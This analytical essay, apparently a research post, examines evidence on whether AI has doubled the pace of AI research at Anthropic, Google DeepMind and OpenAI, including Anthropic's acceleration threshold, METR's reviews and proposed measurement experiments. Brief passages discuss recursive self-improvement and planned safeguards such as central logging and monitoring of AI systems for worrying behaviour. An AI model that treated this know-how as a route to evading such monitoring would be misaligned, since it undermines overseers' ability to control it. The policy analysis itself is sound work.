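Anthropic revised its policy in July 2026 and now recognises two routes to the threshold for automated AI research. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities".
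- The rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to its research. It must also be double the fastest rate the company has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and not to other factors such as more staff or compute.
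- If the trend continues, it must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

Anthropic's threshold is in some ways easier to meet than the claim that AI has doubled the pace of research. AI does not have to cause the whole doubling. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, which would easily meet the condition on causes if progress had doubled. Expecting a doubling is also enough, and Anthropic sets no date by which it has to happen. Under a literal reading, a company that felt sure in 2026 of a doubling in 2028 would already have met this condition.

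The two comparisons make the threshold harder to reach. Suppose a lab's models used to gain 14 points a year on a capability index, but would now gain only 7 without AI because ideas have become harder to find. If AI keeps the pace at 14, the progress speedup is 2, but the models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided in July that such a case would not count, because AI might only keep offsetting the slowdown. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

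The fastest earlier rate may also be well above the average. If new training methods had raised the pace to 1.5 times its old level for three model generations before AI contributed much, Anthropic would need three times the old pace to cross the threshold. This matters because both Anthropic and METR think factors other than AI drove much of the speedup in late 2025.

In 2025, Anthropic used a very different baseline, the average pace of progress from 2018 to early 2024. It estimated that the effective compute of the world's best model grew about 35-fold a year over that period. Doubling that pace would have meant growth of more than 1,000-fold in a year. The 81-fold growth in the current policy's example of a doubling is only about 1.24 times the 2018–2024 pace. The example is only illustrative, but a lab could meet the current threshold and fall far short of the 2025 one.

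### What does crossing it require?

Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to pause. The company plans to do the following:

- Complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers.
- Keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. Anthropic calls this "eyes on everything".
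- Assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings.
- Make its own testers better at getting around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses.
- Report its progress and findings, with review by at least one independent outside expert.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic planned to take serious steps on security and monitoring by the time it reached the threshold. Anthropic said in April that it had already launched part of this work, the security research projects.

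Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. A developer at this point should be able to argue convincingly that neither attackers backed by leading states nor its own insiders, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to these standards unilaterally.

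Anthropic has promised to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals. If it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can already make that argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are as good as theirs. Neither promise is likely to apply while several labs are close in capability and some of them have weaker safety measures.

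Crossing the threshold can also require outside review. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold, and Anthropic removes so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions, at least one external reviewer must see the private version. This rule is awkward to apply because it depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, while "dramatic acceleration" describes the company's overall trend.

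### The February report

At the start of 2026, Anthropic was using an older, lower threshold: full automation of entry-level AI research. On February 10 it said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy, and in its February risk report it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field.

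METR reviewed that argument and, in May, published its finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the staff survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and thought the results gave little evidence about the level of risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and each of the 16 respondents made up 6% of the sample. Even if all 16 had been chosen at random and had given the same answer, as many as one in six staff could plausibly have disagreed.

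METR's objection to the report's logic was more important. Anthropic had argued as if the danger began when AI could fully automate research, and had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before then. A model that cannot replace any researcher may still help all of them work faster, so a lab could double its pace of research without automating any job.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. This is good evidence against full automation but much weaker evidence about the pace of research inside Anthropic, which outsiders might not notice. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone.

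### What the public and private August reports said

In its next risk report, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI but did not yet believe it was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. The report covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, including one it called Model 2, which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes as apparently more powerful than the company's best public model.

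Anthropic explained the 2025 speedup much as METR later did. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup, but as believing that its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing". Anthropic therefore already accepted that AI was contributing substantially, and the main uncertainty was whether the total effect had reached twofold.

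The public report's only statement on this point was that leading indicators suggested an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". A leading indicator is a measure that should change before the scores of finished models do. Readers could reasonably have taken "less than a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5.

METR, which saw the private report, disclosed in its November review that the report's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures for a leading indicator.

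Anthropic's public statement was literally correct, because a factor of 1.97 is less than 2. But at 1.97 times its old pace, a lab makes two years of progress, minus 11 days, in one year. No available method can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR therefore had good grounds for finding that the public report understated the acceleration.

The omission also affected readers who had credited the company with candour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, written without access to the central estimate, welcomed how much the August report revealed, some of it alarming. It counted the report as moderately good news, on the assumption that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

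METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, but according to Zinner, most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who had worked on the question leaned towards thinking it had not. The two judgments are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of a doubling at 35%, for example, can call it plausible and still think it probably hasn't happened.

Anthropic could also have crossed the threshold even if METR was right that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. A doubled pace is an early warning about later models, which may arrive before a company has prepared for them. The models Anthropic already had could be fairly safe even if they were speeding up the development of dangerous ones.

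### Comparing a wide estimate with a sharp line

The threshold is exactly 2, but nobody can measure the pace of progress exactly. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how much confidence the rule requires. The table is based on the assumption that the interval's bounds would change in proportion to the central estimate.

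| When to declare the threshold met | Central estimate needed | Met at 1.9? |
|---|---|---|
| When the interval includes 2 | 1.36 | Yes |
| When the central estimate is 2 | 2 | No |
| When the whole interval is above 2 | 2.53 | No |

The choice of rule could make a difference of many months. If a lab's pace rose steadily over a year to 2.8 times its old level, it would take nearly eight months to go from 1.36 to 2.53 times that level, even if analysts could estimate the current pace without delay.

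It is more useful to ask how likely a doubling is and what each kind of mistake would cost. If errors are spread roughly as the interval suggests, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. Call this probability p. A false alarm costs F, in unnecessary precautions, and a missed doubling costs M, in precautions taken too late. Declaring the threshold met has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not declaring it has an expected cost of p × M. Declaring it is therefore better when

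M ÷ F > (1 − p) ÷ p

With p at 0.4, the right-hand side is 1.5. If missing a doubling would be at least 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm, Anthropic should act as though it had crossed the threshold, even though it probably has not. The case for acting is strong because better logs, security and outside review would be worth having anyway. A rule that required a long pause would make false alarms much more harmful and justify waiting for better evidence.

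The calculation accounts only for random scatter in the benchmark scores. The probability would be lower if METR's baseline was unusually slow, and higher if the pace rose during the year.

Anthropic's wording does not settle which rule to use. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling itself, but it need only be plausible that AI caused it. Expecting a doubling seems to require more than a 40% chance of one, so METR could call a crossing plausible while Anthropic denied that it had met the threshold, without either misreading the policy.

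A single threshold also gives small revisions too much influence. If Anthropic corrected a few benchmark scores and the estimate rose from 1.97 to 2.03, its safety plans would formally change even though the risk had barely changed. Phasing in safeguards, with some starting at 1.5 and stricter ones later, would avoid this. Anthropic suggests in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding precautions, may be sensible.

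### From "not met" to "met"

Anthropic changed its public position within days of METR's review, mostly in the prospectus for its share offering. Zinner compared the successive versions.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report on the July models | Threshold not met |
| October 26 | Prospectus | It might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards |
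| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had recognised an acceleration late in the past |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Threshold met, on the basis of expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because the system card concerns one model and the amendment concerns the company's direction. Anthropic also wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff, so it must have met the threshold through expected acceleration.

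It makes sense to let expectations count, because benchmark scores reflect how productive research was before a model was finished, and an analyst needs several models to establish a trend. By then, the lab may have spent months working at the faster pace. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". A warning issued only after conclusive scores would come too late to be much use.

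But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them from the published assessment.

The announcement is also harder to interpret because it appeared in a prospectus. Companies have reason to describe risks broadly in these documents, since investors can sue over the ones they leave out. A claim that AI will soon double the pace of research may also attract investors. But Anthropic would take a legal risk by reporting a determination it had not made. The filing is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic expects a doubling, and much weaker evidence that one had already happened.

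Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than Anthropic's public statements. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, she wrote that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Most of the researchers who leaned the other way were judging where Anthropic stood on July 15, whereas METR's newer report ran to October and included three models that Anthropic finished after June. Cotra may also have given more weight to the word "expect". Her reading is reasonable, but METR's central estimate for October is close enough to 2 that the same evidence is also consistent with Anthropic being just short of the threshold.

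Sam McCandlish did not say on November 5 whether Anthropic had met the threshold. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, he said the company's forthcoming analysis of its pace would also cover new security and safety measures and its position under the policy. Anthropic also promised more information in the Mythos 5.2 card and the November 10 filing. When Zinner wrote on November 12, the determination appeared in the filing but not in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications".

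On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment work. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei asked Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier lab.

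Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that Anthropic's October 26 prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. If this is the same delay, Anthropic chose it before declaring the threshold met. The commentary also objects that outsiders cannot verify the original training date, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait.

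The wait could still slow research. Anthropic finished three models between July and October, roughly one every five weeks. If each advanced the frontier, a 14-day wait would keep the company's newest model out of capabilities research more than a third of the time. Research would slow by much less than that, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

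## What do OpenAI and Google DeepMind report?

AI writes most of Google DeepMind's code, but the lab found no significant acceleration. This makes it the best counterexample to the idea that a lab doubles its pace once it reaches that point. OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret, because one of its measures has sped up about sevenfold and another by less than a fifth.

### Google DeepMind's finding

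Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the risks of Gemini 4 Argon, the flagship model Google released in October 2026. The report found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved.

The iXBT article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* reports that Google tracks its models on an internal index of 92 tests. The index grew by 0.091 points a month before April 1, 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards, a 1.3-fold increase in pace that was not statistically significant. The Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power. Google also surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists, and rated the risk of AI accelerating AI research as low for now.

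The change could be real even though it is not statistically significant. After six months at the faster rate, the index would be only about 0.16 points above its old trend, and one unusually strong model could account for much of that. The break date could also hide an earlier acceleration. Suppose Google's pace had risen to 1.9 times its old level in October 2025, as METR estimates Anthropic's did, and the baseline was the year to April 2026. Half of the baseline would already be at the faster pace, so its average would be 1.45 times the old pace, and growth since April would look only 1.3 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.45).

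That is probably just a coincidence, because Google seems to have had a poor start to 2026. In July, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) described staff who felt one step behind their competitors. A DeepMind employee who had worked on training models told Axios that Google had not made coding agents a priority while it was defending its search business against ChatGPT.

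According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by spring 2026. The share tripled in about a year and a half, but DeepMind's index sped up by a factor of perhaps 1.3. This is evidence against inferring a research speedup from the share of code that AI writes.

Google's figures on delegation are less telling because they measure autonomy rather than speed. Agents handled 7.5% of pull requests entirely by themselves in April and 11.9% in September, so about 88% still needed human input. That 88% would include a change that an engineer steered for ten minutes but that might have taken her a day by hand. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI helped them mainly by assisting people, and Anthropic's models sped up anyway. It matters more that Google's staff still chose research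 directions, designed experiments and worked out why training had gone wrong themselves. Argon could solve only about half of the tasks in one internal test.

### "Self-improvement" seven weeks later

At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, gave the *Financial Times* a very different impression. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), he attributed faster model development and better performance to advances in recursive self-improvement. Mathur also reports that he credited it with the recent leap in the models' capabilities, in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升* (2026) gives a more guarded account, in which he credited self-improvement with part of the progress and gave no figure for its effect.

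Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said something similar earlier. In the same week as the safety report, he said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors.

Both statements can be true. AI could be a major factor in Google's gains while only offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas, in which case the index would show a straight line. Kavukcuoglu was also talking about the speed of releases. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 for different uses within a few months, and a lab can release models more often without improving its best one any faster.

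Or the pace may have changed after the report, though Kavukcuoglu could hardly have had firm evidence of that from the index. If the pace had doubled on October 1, the index would have been about 0.18 points above the old trend by the end of November, barely more than the gap Google had just treated as noise.

The incentives also differed. A finding of acceleration in the safety report would have made Argon look riskier, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining how a company that plans to spend around $205 billion this year, mostly on AI infrastructure, had caught up with its rivals. The safety report deserves more weight for the period up to September because it contains measurements. The only evidence for October and November is Kavukcuoglu's word, and he did not say how large the acceleration was.

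### What would OpenAI's researchers give up to keep their agents?

OpenAI has published two reports on how AI affects its own research. By the time of the first, in September, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI noted that its researchers had both more compute and better agents by then, so we can't tell from this record how much each contributed.

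In its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents finish research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise may not be purely a gain in ability.

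The most useful result for judging the pace of research comes from an OpenAI survey, reported in the iXBT article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

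We can convert these answers into a speedup using the formula that combines labour and compute, with a labour exponent of 0.4. A team that loses 30% of its compute works at 0.7^0.6, or 81%, of its former pace. If that is the most compute the team would give up to keep its agents, the agents raise its pace by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.81, or 1.24.

| | Median answer | Speedup it implies | Answer that would imply a doubling |
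|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute given up | 30% | 1.24 | 69% |
| Share of headcount given up | 40% | 1.23 | 82% |

The answers to the two questions agree surprisingly well, and neither is near a doubling. Labour exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 give speedups from 1.1 to 1.4. The answers may be too low, since people dislike trading away colleagues and some respondents may have assumed that they could fall back on older agents. The question was also hypothetical and about a team, not the lab. Still, respondents had to weigh agents against something scarce, which leaves less room for general enthusiasm than asking "how many times more productive are you?"

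Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports another internal poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model. The comparison resembles the "High" level for AI self-improvement in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reached that level if it helped as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. One test for the next level, "Critical", was whether a generation's progress took a fifth of the time it did in 2024. A lab could therefore double its pace well after its models reach "High" and well before they reach "Critical".

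The researchers' accounts of where ideas came from also suggest a modest effect so far. Pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said that his or her main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all of the ideas for both models.

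OpenAI also keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The company compared this with Epoch AI's estimate that the best models from all developers have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. The ratio is 1.17, but unlike Anthropic's slope ratio, it compares OpenAI with the whole industry rather than with its own past. OpenAI would appear to have sped up 2.7-fold if the baseline were Epoch AI's figure for models without extended reasoning, which is 6 points a year.

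### The sevenfold fall in pretraining loss

Four days after the second report, OpenAI published a measure that seems to show a far larger acceleration. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest phase of training.

During pretraining, a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI measures loss on part of its internal code that it keeps out of training.

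| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |

(The last column assumes natural logarithms and is a geometric mean.)

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

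That should not happen under standard scaling laws, which describe loss as a fixed floor plus a part that shrinks by the same proportion each time effective compute grows by a given factor. Steady growth in compute therefore brings smaller and smaller falls in loss. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and every tenfold increase in effective compute removes a tenth of the rest. A model's loss would fall from 0.90 to 0.86, then to 0.824, then to about 0.79.

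For loss to fall seven times as fast from a given level, the logarithm of a lab's effective compute has to grow seven times as fast. If effective compute used to grow fourfold a year, it would now have to grow 4^7-fold, or about 16,000-fold. No lab could buy that many chips, so the lab would need vastly better algorithms. But if effective compute for pretraining had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, 17-fold growth a year would be enough.

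OpenAI's baseline was much closer to the second case. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model from February 2025, which scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5.

OpenAI had ordinary reasons not to scale up pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explained in October 2025 that the company was short of chips and had found that training models to reason was a cheaper way to improve them. Another hundredfold increase in pretraining would have used about half of its chips for three months. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch's researchers already expected growth to resume with GPT-6. A long flat stretch followed by a steep fall is roughly what one would expect from a delay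 in building data centres, even without help from AI.

OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and "only in a smaller part to automation", though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Since he describes this as a future possibility, he probably doesn't think it explains the curve he published.

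The curve itself is also open to doubt. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published scores may not be adjusted for this. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. The test also consists of code, so training on more code could lower the loss without improving the model as much at other things.

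Loss would be a poor gauge of overall progress even if it were measured perfectly. Reasoning made models far more capable between 2023 and 2025 without lowering loss. The distortion runs the other way near the floor, where small falls in loss can bring large gains in ability. The factor of seven therefore shows that OpenAI's pretraining sped up sharply in 2026, but not that the company's research as a whole became even twice as fast.

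### What do time horizons add?

METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. By then, public models could complete tasks that take humans up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate, compared with tasks of about an hour in March 2025.

Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold a year. Under the older trend, they doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, so they are now growing 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. But the doubling time had already fallen to about four months before agents did much of the labs' work, and growth has sped up only 1.1-fold since. The 1.9-fold increase is therefore weaker evidence for a doubling of the pace of research than it seems.

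There is also no reason to think each doubling takes the same amount of research. Once models have learned to plan and correct their mistakes, going from 16-hour to 32-hour tasks may take less research than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks did. If so, horizons would grow faster even at a constant pace of research. And the trend follows the best models from any developer, so it cannot show the pace of research inside one lab.

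The tasks are also tidier than research. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, mistakes rarely have lasting consequences, no other agents are involved, and few tasks require using a scarce resource sparingly. Using chips sparingly is a large part of a researcher's job when her lab is short of them.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough comparison with real work. OpenAI published rates for two bands of task length, and in the longer one, four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. If we fit METR's type of curve to both bands, the estimated 50% time horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The October figure is less than a tenth of 27 hours. The 80% horizon would have grown only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

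Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar point with the same company's data. He found that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, and concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He is right about how much AI can do now, but how fast that is growing is less certain, because researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder jobs, which keeps the success rate down. Even an agent that fails to finish a four-hour task alone may save its user three hours.

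### Can we compare the three labs?

| Lab and measure | Recent pace ÷ comparison pace | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AECI | 1.9 | Its own models, March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, index of 92 tests | 1.3 (not significant) | Its own models before April 2026 |
| OpenAI, internal version of the ECI | 1.17 | All developers' best models since September 2024 |
| OpenAI, pretraining loss | About 7 | Its own models, 2022 to 2025 |

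The four ratios cannot be used to rank the labs, because Google's recent period is half as long as Anthropic's, and OpenAI's 1.17 might be quite different if the company divided by its own earlier pace.

The labs differ in how much they use agents. In August, OpenAI's research staff logged about three hours of agents' work for every hour of their own, while Anthropic's employees logged about six from interactive use alone. By October, according to Infobae, the average OpenAI researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Most of OpenAI's growth in agent use is therefore too recent to have had much effect on finished models, and its low index ratio is weak evidence of the pace it will reach in 2027. Google's published measure, the share of pull requests it delegates completely, cannot be converted into agent hours.

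Each company's interests also affect what it discloses. OpenAI argues that governments should require labs to report signs of self-improvement, and its own reports support that case. Anthropic defended its redactions to METR's report by calling the details commercially sensitive. That defence is weaker now that OpenAI has published its loss curve, at least for this kind of data. However, Mowshowitz notes that securities law may keep Anthropic from releasing similar figures until its post-listing quiet period ends on December 14. Almost immediately after OpenAI published its curve, Microsoft, also a listed company, reported a loss of 0.819 on the same test data for its MAI-2 base model, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

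## What measurements would show whether the speedup is twofold?

METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace. To isolate AI's effect, we would need to know how fast the lab would progress today without AI, given its present staff, chips and unsolved problems. Nobody can observe that directly, but a lab could estimate parts of it with internal experiments.

"Without AI" could describe a lab that has just switched off its agents or one that never had them. After switching them off, staff would struggle for weeks with code they had not written and skills they had not used lately. A lab that never had agents would have hired and organised itself to work by hand. Briefly removing agents therefore tends to exaggerate how much they help.

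### Withholding AI from individual tasks

The simplest experiment copies METR's trials. Staff list the tasks they plan to do, the lab randomly chooses which ones they may use AI for, and it compares how long the tasks take with and without AI. METR's second trial broke down because many developers refused to work without AI or withheld the tasks best suited to it. A lab could avoid much of this by using tasks its teams had already scheduled and telling employees to follow the random assignment. But it can't make them try equally hard on both sets of tasks, and employees who want to keep using AI have a reason to work slowly without it.

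The choice of tasks also determines what the experiment measures. Tasks from the lab's 2024 records, before it had coding agents, would give the speedup on old work, which is METR's lower bound on value uplift. Tasks from this month would give the upper bound, because they include jobs that nobody would do by hand.

Suppose the lab wants to tell a true speedup of 2 from one of 1.5. Analysts usually compare the logarithms of completion times, which turns ratios into differences. A speedup of 2 lowers the average log time by ln 2, or 0.69, and a speedup of 1.5 lowers it by 0.41, so the experiment has to detect a gap of 0.29. The number of tasks it needs in each group, with AI and without, is

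n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

Here d is the gap and s is the standard deviation of log times. The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, so if the true speedup were 1.5, the lab would wrongly reject that figure in 5% of experiments. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so if the true speedup were 2, the lab would rule out 1.5 in four experiments out of five. If s is 1, the lab needs about 190 tasks in each group.

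A standard deviation of 1 means that if a typical task takes two hours, about two thirds of tasks take between 44 minutes and 5.4 hours. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, that log times roughly follow a bell curve, and that they vary equally with and without AI.

| Telling a speedup of 2 from | Gap in log time | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 0.69 | 33 |
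| 1.5 | 0.29 | 190 |
| 1.8 | 0.11 | About 1,400 |
| 1.9 | 0.05 | About 6,000 |

The version with 190 tasks in each group would take little of a frontier lab's staff time. If a typical task takes two hours without AI and AI halves that, all 380 tasks would take about 940 hours, or 24 working weeks, of which only about eight would be lost by working without AI. Adjusting for developers' forecasts of how long tasks will take could reduce the number of tasks needed. In METR's first trial, these forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. If the same is true of log times, the adjustment removes 36% of the variance, and about 120 tasks in each group would be enough. But the lab would need more tasks if AI helped some people much more than others.

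A clean result would still measure only the task speedup. Suppose the lab measured exactly 2, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 2.4. The experiment would have given a minor bug fix the same weight as work that shaped the next model, and it would not have tested whether the lab had enough chips to use the time saved. Even if staff did everything twice as fast, the progress speedup would be only about 1.3 under Greenblatt's rule.

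### Withholding only the newest model

Staff would probably object less to using an older model than to using none. METR has piloted a comparison in which participants had either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a trained model further training) run faster. Scoring the result after a fixed amount of human time avoids having to time people while agents work in the background.

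However, this comparison gives the gain from one model to the next, not the gain over having no AI. Multiplying several such gains to estimate the total also compounds their errors. If three successive models each make staff 1.3 times as productive as the one before, the total gain is 2.2-fold. But if every estimate is off by 10% in the same direction, the total could be as low as 1.6-fold or as high as 2.9-fold.

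A lab could run a similar test whenever it finishes a model by giving teams access in random order. For example, after its planned 14-day wait, Anthropic could give a new model to a randomly chosen half of its teams at once and to the other half four weeks later. The delay is a drawback, but every team would eventually get the model.

But four weeks may be too short. Teams need time to learn what a new model can do, and a better training method can take months to reach a finished model. Anthropic has recently released a new model every five weeks, so the next one might come out before the results did. Teams still waiting for the new model would also benefit from code that other teams had improved with it, which would make the gain look smaller than it was.

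### Withholding AI from people

Another possible design on METR's list is to randomise by person, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. People could then choose work that suits their tools, as they normally do, and the lab could compare the value of what they produced. But METR warns that this design has less statistical power, and that even more people may refuse to join if they risk losing AI altogether.

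The loss of power can be large because one person's tasks tend to resemble each other. If each person does ten tasks, and the correlation between the log times of one person's tasks is 0.2, the required 190 tasks must be multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. In each group, the lab would need about 530 tasks from 54 people. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, and assigning tasks instead of letting participants choose them. Both should reduce refusals, but assigned tasks are less representative of a researcher's normal week.

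### Asking managers what agents are worth

Surveys cost far less than experiments. OpenAI has already asked research staff how much compute or headcount they would give up to keep their agents. A lab could similarly ask managers how many extra people their teams would need to get as much done without AI.

If managers were asked how many more people they would need to replace their teams' AI agents, their answers would have to be converted into a speedup, because doubling a team's headcount is worth less than doubling everyone's speed. Suppose a manager of ten people says she would need ten more. If doubling the team is worth as much as making the original ten 1.5 times as fast, her answer implies a labour uplift of 1.5, not 2.

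The lab could make the choice real by giving each manager one budget to spend on agents, chips or staff. But their spending would show only what the last dollar on agents is worth. A team may stop buying more agent time because it would add little, even if losing all the time it already buys would halve its output.

Better-worded survey questions might also help. A reader of Redwood Research's post on the Mythos Preview survey suggested that outsiders write the questions they want labs to ask, since lab leaders may not have had time to work them out. METR remains hopeful about surveys that combine careful questions with records of how people spend their time.

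### Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed target

Counts of tasks and code measure effort, but a lab can also track what its research achieves. Each quarter, it could record how much compute its latest methods need to match the ability of one of its 2024 models. If that amount used to fall fourfold a year, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would make it fall 16-fold a year.

Repeating old training runs with new methods takes computing power, so a lab would be tempted to use a small model. But some improvements help only at large scale, and a test on a small model would miss them. A test that aims to match the 2024 model would also miss progress on abilities that model lacked. Much of the data needed already exists, since a list quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz says METR received historical figures for algorithmic efficiency at Anthropic in both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

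A public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, works on the same principle. Competitors try to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible. METR's *Notes* lists an April 2026 study that sorted the contest's improvements by whether people or agents had contributed them. Even a perfect record of this kind cannot give the speedup, because it does not show how much later a person would have found each agent's improvement.

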